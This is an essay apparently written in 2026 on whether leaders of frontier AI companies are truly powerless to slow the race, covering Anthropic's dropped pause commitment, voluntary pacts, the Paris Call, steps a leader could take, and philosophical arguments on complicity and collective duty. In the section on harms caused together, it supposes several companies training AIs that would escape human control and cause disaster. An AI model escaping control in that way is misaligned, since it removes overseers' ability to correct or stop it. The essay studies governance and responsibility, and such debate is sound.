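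In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They say the public is in no immediate danger and that the newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, rather than several years from now.

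The government had a large part in this. The companies promptly told it about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had also asked them to pause their cryptography research. The statement announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

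The first premise of the powerlessness claim works better for codebreaking than for training AI. If Anthropic finds a weak cipher before a hostile government does, banks and hospitals can replace it, which makes the government's later discovery less useful. Building a dangerous model first doesn't make rivals' models any safer. Anthropic may learn how to control such models and share what it learns, but that benefit is much less certain than the benefit of replacing a cipher.

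The statement is also a rare case of OpenAI and Anthropic announcing the same restraint together. Each gave up some scientific credit but lost little competitive advantage to the other, because both were withholding the same kind of information.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency. In a 2024 version, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

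In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from version 3 of the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Jared Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to TIME, the company will still consider a delay if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

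Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped in 2023. And some of the safeguards it had planned for later models, such as protection against the best state-backed hackers, were beyond any single company.

The third reason is the strongest, because a promise that a company can't keep is of little use. It supports asking for help with security, but doesn't explain why Anthropic should keep training if the help never comes. The first reason could equally support more caution, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous might decide to wait. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he understood the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that causes alarm.

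OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written similar exceptions into their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, publicly announce the change to its requirements, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

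OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but they still allow standards to fall a long way. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be the more careful of the two. If Google then responds in the same way, the most careless company has helped to set everyone's standard. Each company can also truthfully say that its own change added little to the danger, even if the changes together add a lot.

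There is no public record of Anthropic pausing under its old promise. Nine months after withdrawing that promise, the company announced the six-week delay, which went beyond any commitment it had made. The delay shows that a leader can be cautious without a written commitment. But outsiders could have held Anthropic to the old promise, whereas now they have to trust Amodei's judgment each time.

### Pacts without a law behind them

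In early September Altman told an all-hands meeting at OpenAI that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, noted that getting competitors to agree might be hard. The next day Altman and the leaders of three competitors publicly agreed that AI should slow down, but no joint pause followed. Within two weeks the companies faced an antitrust lawsuit, and by October some were asking for an exemption.

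OpenAI then turned to written proposals. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures, and promised concrete proposals on pacing soon. Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. It proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In less than three months, the idea of a pause had led to a discussion of standards.

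The leaders have been more successful at letting outsiders in. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, Altman said OpenAI would follow, and it did. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, a way to settle disputes, and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods may partly answer Karpf's worry that evaluators will be hoping for jobs at the companies they assess. Anthropic acted alone and its main rival matched it within about two months, without a treaty or an exemption, though this step was easy to match.

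The widest agreement so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) declares that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI by itself. That is true, but it is much weaker than the claim that leaders are powerless, because a company that cannot manage every risk can still reduce some.

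The developers who signed made several promises:

- They will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks.
- They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work towards clear internal governance with independent oversight.

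Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agreed to work on sharing warnings about serious incidents. The shutdown promise is the most specific. OpenAI described its 35-second system nine days later, though work on it probably began well before the meeting.

Published lists of the declaration's signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, counts six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration was open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

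The absences matter more than the signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier companies on either list. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did China or the United States, although Bessent joined the discussion. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and it sets no shared limits on risk. Like the White House accord, it asks companies to check their models but does not address how fast they should build them.

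Companies have so far agreed easily to steps that require little of each of them, such as using evaluators and shutdown systems. They have not agreed on anything that would hold back a leading model for months. Such an agreement may be impossible, but the public record contains no specific offer that a rival refused.

### The steps still open to a leader

A leader could begin most of the steps below tomorrow. The table ranks them by how much their success depends on other people, from least to most.

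| Step | What it needs from others |
|---|---|
| 1. Spend more on safety | Almost nothing |
| 2. Publish more about risks | Outsiders who can use the information |
| 3. Give outsiders a veto | A capable evaluator and the consent of the company's board |
| 4. Pause alone | Nothing to make the company's own models safer; restraint from rivals to slow the industry |
| 5. Make lobbying match public statements | Legislators willing to pass a law |
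| 6. Leave the field | Successors and rivals who are at least as careful |
| 7. Promise to slow down if named rivals do | Every named rival, and tolerant antitrust authorities |

**Spending more on safety** would reduce the chance of an accident inside the company, which is where Amodei expects the danger to start. OpenAI's monitoring shows that a company can devote a lot of computing power to safety and stay at the frontier. The best objection is that outsiders can't easily tell whether the money goes where the leader says. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superhuman AI, and Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it. Safety research can also speed up the race. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and it helped make ChatGPT a product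 people wanted to buy.

**Publishing more about risks** helps employees, customers and legislators judge whether a company is being careful. OpenAI's accounts of its own failures gave other laboratories and the government something specific to respond to. However, the cryptography findings could also help attackers, and details about research progress could help competitors, which is why Anthropic removed material from METR's report. A company that chooses what to publish can also leave out whatever is most embarrassing. Independent evaluators can reduce that problem if they are allowed to say publicly that something important is missing.

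A **veto for outside evaluators** would go further. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that its evaluators can stop a training run, so for now their main power is to report what they find. An AI company could agree by contract not to take certain steps without an evaluator's consent, as borrowers often do with banks. This would address the main weakness of OpenAI's reviews, which is that the company's own leaders can reject the advice.

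The evaluator would need a standard for saying no, which would be hard to set. Pachocki and Kaplan, who both want to slow down, could not agree on what to measure. Without a clear standard, an evaluator might approve nearly everything for fear of losing access, or block a safe model and help a less careful company get ahead. A veto limited to a few definite conditions would be easier to defend. For example, the evaluator could halt any run while its monitoring system is broken.

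**A pause by one company** is the step that the powerlessness claim rules out, and the best evidence about it so far comes from 2026. OpenAI stayed in the lead group after pauses of eleven days and two weeks, and Anthropic listed successfully on the stock market in the same autumn that it delayed its next model. A company can therefore pause for a few weeks and stay competitive. The evidence doesn't cover a six-month pause, which would be longer than the usual lead of one American company over another. Investors might also react badly, since AI shares fell in the week after the leaders called for a slowdown, as Martin noted. And a pause helps only if the company uses the time well. Ideally, the company would publish a condition for restarting and outsiders would confirm that it had been met, so that nobody would have to argue about how long the pause should last.

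**Lobbying for what one says in public** costs a company very little money. A leader could publish the company's position on every AI bill, fund campaigns for the bills that would bind it, and leave trade associations that oppose them. Brockman's decision not to make his second donation was a small step in this direction. Successful lobbying could have a large effect, because a law would also bind rivals. But Congress may do nothing, as it did after Amodei's requests. A company that lobbies for rules may also be accused of trying to burden its competitors, though it can weaken that charge by supporting rules that would cost it more than them.

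**Leaving the field** would be the most dramatic step. Jacob Coxon helped start the September argument when he resigned and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. A chief executive who resigned for the same reason would attract far more attention, but could do it only once, and his successor might be less worried about the danger. Even if a company closed, its staff might continue the work elsewhere. In 2023, OpenAI's employees were ready to move to Microsoft within three days. Leaving makes most sense for someone who has lost the argument inside the company and has something specific to tell the public.

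A leader could make a **conditional promise**, such as a three-month delay that begins only once named rivals have promised the same. This option comes last because it does nothing unless rivals respond, though it may have the largest effect if they do. The frontier companies have already written down what they may do if a competitor is reckless, but only OpenAI, in its 2018 charter, has written down what it will do if a competitor is careful.

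Some American states are using conditional promises to try to change how the country elects presidents. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the members together hold a majority of electoral votes. They don't yet have that majority, so the compact has not taken effect. A state that signs early risks nothing if the others refuse. A company that made the first conditional promise would be in the same position, so premise 1 would not be an objection to making one.

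Antitrust law would be an obstacle to a leader who publicly offered to delay dangerous AI if competitors did the same. In 2004 an executive at Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a conference call that it would stop cutting prices if its only major competitor did too. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an illegal invitation to collude, even though the competitor never accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006. An offer to delay dangerous AI has a much better purpose but the same form, and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, has said that he doubts the AI companies' motives. A leader could ask the commission for an advisory opinion before making the offer. If the commission objected, he would have better evidence that the law was stopping him.

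## Responsibility when others would do it anyway

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Leaders of frontier companies offer the same excuse when they say their rivals would continue if they stopped.

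They may be right about their rivals and still be doing something wrong. A looter who stays at home won't save the shop, but that doesn't entitle him to a television. Written out, the excuse is a short argument:

1. A person is responsible only for what he can change.
2. If he stops, the same harm will follow.
3. So he is not responsible for the harm.

In *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, the newspaper columnist Dobie (2026) rejects outright the excuse that others would do the work anyway. He thinks it takes "a certain moral depravity" to admit that one's work can harm people and refuse to stop voluntarily. Philosophers have argued about the excuse for half a century, often using weapons research as their example, and many find it harder to dismiss than he does.

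### George and the keener rival

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of supporting them falls on his wife. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist says that the laboratory will continue its work anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will advance the research faster.

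A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce overall, will tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was wrong. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. He argued that this leaves out the ordinary moral idea that a person has a special responsibility for his own actions that he doesn't have for anyone else's. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to drop it whenever other people's plans changed which act would produce the most well-being.

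A leader who defends building AI by saying that a keener rival would do it anyway is reasoning like the utilitarian, and he has to accept the rest of the utilitarian's view. If George must take the job because of what the other chemist would do, he is also responsible for every other harm he could have prevented. In the same way, the leader's argument may show that he was right to join the race, but it also makes him responsible for any harm he could have prevented his rivals from causing.

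Williams admitted that examples like his arbitrarily restrict what the person can do and leave out how he got into the situation. Both points matter here because Altman, Amodei and Musk could each do almost anything they liked, and they founded their laboratories themselves, whereas George has a family to feed and only one job offer, at a laboratory somebody else built.

The older chemist wants George partly because George would do the work with less zeal. A founder who takes the job to keep it from someone reckless, and then works just as fast, can't use that part of the justification. He needs a different one, such as that his finished models will be safer.

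### The case for taking the job

That justification can be very strong. Suppose that by running a leading AI company, a careful person could lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. Someone who refused because he wanted no part in a dangerous business would be putting his own innocence ahead of those lives.

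Jonathan Glover made this criticism of moral purity in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975), a reply to Williams. He discusses a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover objects that people who live by it keep their hands clean while others are likely to suffer the consequences. He compares them to a wicked old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off because the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

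The consequentialist defence of building AI is serious, but it holds only if the founder really is safer than whoever would take his place and does not speed up everybody else. As an invented example, suppose that without him a rival will build the first very powerful AI, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. His own company has a one in three chance of building it first, in which case the chance of disaster would be 10 per cent. If his rivals behave just as they would have without him, the overall risk falls to about 17 per cent.

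But a new competitor may make the others hurry. If that raises the risk from a rival's AI from 20 to 25 per cent, the founder has achieved nothing, and if the risk rises further, he has made the world more dangerous. If he has underestimated the risk from his own AI and it is really 18 per cent, the rivals' risk only has to rise to 21 per cent to cancel the benefit. But if the rivals copy his precautions, their risk may fall, and then he was right to start the company even if he never wins.

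Nobody knows the true numbers, and founders are badly placed to guess them because they tend to overrate their own virtue and may underrate their rivals'. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pressing ahead. If he is right, some people at Anthropic have been comparing themselves with an imagined replacement who is worse than the real one would be.

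Glover was a consequentialist, yet he thought a scientist in George's position would usually do better to refuse, because of side effects that people who make this excuse overlook. The reluctant scientist could do something useful instead, whereas the man who wants the weapons job probably wouldn't have if he had been turned down. If the reluctant scientist takes the job, colleagues who respect him will think better of weapons work. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

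All of this applies to a careful AI company. A young researcher who would never work for someone who dismisses the danger may well join Anthropic, and her work then contributes to the race. People who praise Anthropic for attracting safety-minded staff rarely consider this drawback of its good reputation.

Glover conceded that side effects will not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job, but it could matter a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell acted differently from everyone else. Williams similarly dismissed the idea that George might set a precedent, because too few people would notice. That reason does not apply to Altman, whose actions many people notice.

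Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When people lose confidence in a currency they sell it, which makes others lose confidence too. A small party can gain votes because it gained some last time. Safety standards may behave the same way, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each made some of theirs depend on what competitors do. In a spiral, one company's decision matters more than its direct effect suggests, though Glover admits it is hard to know where a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

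### Harms that several companies cause together

Even if a leader's choice makes no difference, the argument still depends on its first premise, that people are responsible only for what they can change. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a counterexample. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done wrong, even though they killed him.

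Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The responsible group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose four companies each train an AI that would escape control, and any one of these AIs would be enough to cause a disaster. Each leader could correctly say that stopping alone would not have prevented the disaster, but all four would still have acted wrongly.

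Another of Parfit's cases gives the leaders a better reply. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because the man is about to die anyway and another person will live. Amodei could say he is like Y, because others had started the race before he founded Anthropic and he joined it to save what he could.

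However, Y has this excuse only because nobody can save the poisoned man. Amodei doesn't think a catastrophe is certain. He believes that one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the risk. As long as that is true, anyone who shortens the time available is making things worse.

Parfit also writes that "when the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored." An engineer who designs nuclear reactors should care about a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail on a given day, because there are many components, many reactors and many days. A leader may be almost sure that his rivals would ignore a pause. But if there is one chance in a hundred that they would follow, and following would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the pause would save 800,000 lives on average. Someone who relies on this kind of arithmetic to justify founding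 an AI company can't reject it when it favors a pause.

Christopher Kutz rejects the first premise more directly. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the about 8,000 Allied airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. The city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent, but Kutz holds each airman accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in it. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer quotes Kutz's principle that I am accountable for the harm we do together "independently of the actual difference I make".

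Accountability need not mean the same blame for everyone. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, suggests that the airmen owed regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. We would think badly of an airman who said he didn't care because he had no effect on the number of dead.

Kutz's account fits a company's staff better than rival leaders. One of his examples is Miriam, a pacifist who researches a technology with military uses in a university laboratory funded by the Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes no sense except as part of the larger project. An engineer who prepares training data at OpenAI is in much the same position. But Altman and Amodei are trying to beat each other, so it is a stretch to say they are taking part in one project. Parfit's two gunmen are a better comparison for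 rivals, because they needn't share a plan or even know about each other.

Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people are very good at separating their job from its purpose in their minds. She would ask whether a person's description of his work is coherent given the organisation's aims and rules. By that test, a safety researcher who says "I only make the models safer" has a good answer if the company sometimes holds a model back because of his findings, but a much worse one if his findings only ever help it release models sooner.

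The bombing of Dresden also did actual harm, whereas the AI companies have so far mostly created a risk. If they are doing wrong together, it is by exposing billions of people to that risk without their consent. That can be wrong even if the disaster never happens, just as drunk driving is wrong when the driver gets home safely.

### Constraints of their own making

Most philosophers accept some version of the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If a leader can't stop the race, he has no duty to stop it. But someone who made himself unable to do his duty has a weaker excuse. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1984) imagined a man who promises to meet a friend at six but at five goes to a cinema too far away for him to get back in time. Once the film has started, he can't keep the promise, but he is still to blame for breaking it.

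English criminal law treats threats similarly. A defendant can often escape conviction if someone threatened to kill him unless he committed the crime. In *R v Hasan* (2005), however, the House of Lords held that this defence is unavailable to people who chose to associate with criminals and ought to have foreseen the pressure.

Several leaders of AI companies foresaw the pressure too, since they had warned of a race before they joined it. Musk has the weakest excuse, because he helped found OpenAI, then founded xAI, and is the largest donor to a party whose leaders have refused to pass binding rules. Brockman helped fund a super PAC that opposes state AI laws, so he can't cite the lack of regulation as if he had no part in it. He did stop giving. Altman has raised money on plans for enormous computing projects, and his company opposed California's safety bill in 2024.

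Amodei is partly to blame for the commercial pressure he describes. He added a competitor to the industry and signed computing contracts that make slowing down more expensive, and his company's prospectus presents AI that improves AI as central to the business. He is much less to blame for the government's inaction, because he has argued for binding rules and given money to a group that supports them.

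It is hard to find a leader who did none of these things. Hassabis comes fairly close, because there was hardly an industry to compete in when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and he later spent years asking Google for a structure that would limit its control. But Google had that control because he and his partners had sold DeepMind to it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the laboratory in August 2026, neither founded nor sold it. He can fairly say that he inherited the race, but since accepting the job he has been in George's position and needs George's justification.

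A good reason for the earlier decision can restore the excuse. If the man in Sinnott-Armstrong's example had missed the meeting because he was driving an injured stranger to hospital, nobody would blame him. Amodei could similarly reply that founding Anthropic was right, and that the constraints that came with it are not his fault. That reply depends on whether he met the two conditions for taking the job. It is less convincing for his later choices, because even if a founder needed to start a company to make AI safer, he may not have needed every funding round and contract.

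A leader who limited his own ability to act on his warnings still has a duty to act on them, even if he lacks the power today, just as someone who gambled away borrowed money still owes it. He should bear more of the burden of removing those limits, and his investors' objections are a poor reason for the public to carry the risk instead.

### The duty to organise

Leaders who can't slow the race alone, but could do it together, may have a duty to organise even though the group that could act doesn't exist yet. In 1970, Virginia Held imagined strangers in an underground carriage who see one passenger attack another. None of them could stop the attacker alone, but a few could easily do it together. Held argued that they can be responsible for failing to organise.

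Stephanie Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013) that when only a group could meet an urgent need and no such group exists, each person may have a duty to take steps towards forming one. Parfit similarly concluded that people who have done the best they could individually may still not have done what they ought. In his view, they should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and persuaded the other members to act if they could.

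The powerlessness claim therefore implies a duty that its supporters seldom mention. A leader who says "only coordination would work" ought to be working on coordination. It is harder to say how much effort is enough. The man in the carriage has not done his share if he only mutters that somebody should do something. He has done much more if he points at two people and says, "You take his arms." Amodei has gone well beyond muttering in his essays, and by early December, as Dobie notes, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all asked the government for limits. None of them has yet asked specific rivals for a specific delay.

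In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone who takes part in a harmful system shares a responsibility to change it. She wrote mainly about sweatshops, where shoppers, brands, factory owners and governments all help to sustain bad conditions that none of them intends. She thought a person's share of the responsibility depends on their power, privilege, interest in the outcome and ability to act with others. By privilege she meant benefiting from the present arrangement, and people who benefit can usually give something up more easily.

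The founders of frontier companies have unusual power and privilege. Someone with a billion dollars could give away 3 per cent of it, or $30 million, without changing how he lives, and that would be more than AI safety groups had spent on the midterms by June. An employee with a million dollars who gave the same share would give $30,000, which would have little effect on even one congressional race. The founder can also make a request to the President over lunch, and no employee can do that in his place.

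Employees still have some responsibility, because they can act together, which is Young's fourth consideration. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision within five days in 2023, and researchers from several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* three years later. A few hundred researchers who refuse a task together could stop a training run, while one who refuses alone may achieve nothing except losing her job. For most employees, the duty is probably to help build such a group, without risking more than they can bear, rather than to make a sacrifice alone.

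Young didn't want to blame anyone for the past, because she thought that blame makes people defensive and that responsibility for unjust systems should be about what people do next. Martha Nussbaum disagreed in her foreword to Young's book, arguing that someone who has had such a responsibility for years and done nothing must at some point be guilty of neglecting it. Nussbaum seems right, particularly about people with this much power, because otherwise a leader could acknowledge his responsibility every year, never act on it, and not be at fault.

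### Staying or leaving

People who doubt that their work is excusable usually justify staying by arguing that someone less careful would replace them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman noticed that this reason grows stronger as an organisation gets worse. An official who stays to prevent the worst has more to prevent as the organisation declines, and so may never leave. Hirschman had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. The best protection against staying too long is to decide in advance what would make one leave, and to tell someone who will remember it.

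Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully leave a public evil. A customer who dislikes a restaurant can stop eating there, but a researcher who quits an AI company still lives in the world the company changes, so quitting mainly helps her be heard.

Hinton was 75 when he left Google and had already won the Turing Award, so he lost little by leaving and had no trouble getting attention. He said that Google had acted responsibly and that he wanted to speak without considering the effect on the company. He later supported California's SB 1047, which Google opposed. Umoh observes that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it becomes to separate principled dissent from "retrospective absolution". That is a fair worry about Hinton, who spent decades on this research, but it doesn't affect whether his warnings are true.

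Jacob Coxon was little known outside the industry when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

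Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have become his after six. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he was resigning over what he expected the race to lead to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts had more than 100 million views by the next day, and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

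Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, instead stayed at the company and spoke publicly. He wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Such public admissions are unusual from someone in his position, and this one probably carried more weight because he had stayed.

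Coxon may have been right to leave and Hubinger to stay, because replaceability affects them differently. Anthropic could easily find another pretraining researcher, so Coxon would have done little to make its models safer by staying, and his replacement would not have said publicly what he said. Hubinger's successor might be less worried than he is, so he has a better reason to stay. The excuse that someone else would do the job is therefore at its weakest as a reason for staying in an ordinary job that makes AI more capable, because an employee who is easy to replace prevents little by being there.

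Glover thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Coxon's resignation, for example, gave Hubinger an occasion to say what he did. But employees who share Coxon's fears and stay to influence the company should use their access to raise objections. If they never object, they neither exert that influence nor set the example that resigning would.

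### Whether owners should set the pace at all

The discussion so far has assumed that powerful people should use their power for safety, but many critics would rather they had less power. Stanciuc reports that Coxon objected to private companies deciding by themselves whether to develop such systems. The same objection applies to a decision to slow down. If AI would lead to better medicines, four unelected executives who agreed to delay it by two years would be making sick people wait for treatment.

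In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. His argument gives a reason to object to the executives' power even when they use it well. If the public is safe only because Amodei is cautious, its safety depends on him staying cautious and on whoever succeeds him.

Delay does real harm, although the harm is easy to exaggerate. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would eventually prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, a six-week delay would lead to around 70,000 more deaths. The delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 115,000. People who think the danger is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate will readily accept the delay, provided that the six weeks do some good, but people who think the danger is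 imaginary will not. That disagreement is a good reason for the public to decide, since either choice puts the public's lives at risk.

Racing is no more democratic than slowing down, because an owner who trains the next model as fast as he can is also choosing the pace for everyone. More Americans seem to want him to slow down than to hurry. Until a legislature acts, the owners will set the pace whatever they do. The objection that slowing down is undemocratic doesn't settle which speed they should choose in the meantime, but it does give them a reason to prefer methods that hand the decision to someone else.

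A leader who holds back his own model is refusing to do something he thinks is dangerous, which anybody may do. If he and his rivals secretly agree to hold everyone back, they are governing without permission. The difference is clearest when the company is small, because people can easily go elsewhere. It is less clear when a company has few competitors, since its refusal alone can decide what people have, as when the only baker in a village closes. Frontier companies are starting to hold that kind of power.

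Political spending is the most awkward case. If Musk threatened to ruin every senator who opposed a safety law, he might get a good law by the same method that makes people distrust the AI super PACs. The duty to organise can't require that, because it would leave voters with even less say. It can require a leader to ask openly for rules that bind his own company, to accept outside checks that he can't overrule, and to publish what legislators need to judge the danger for themselves. If Congress then held a proper debate and chose fast AI development, the leader could still refuse to build the next model, but he would have no right to use his money to control the next Congress and stop everyone else.
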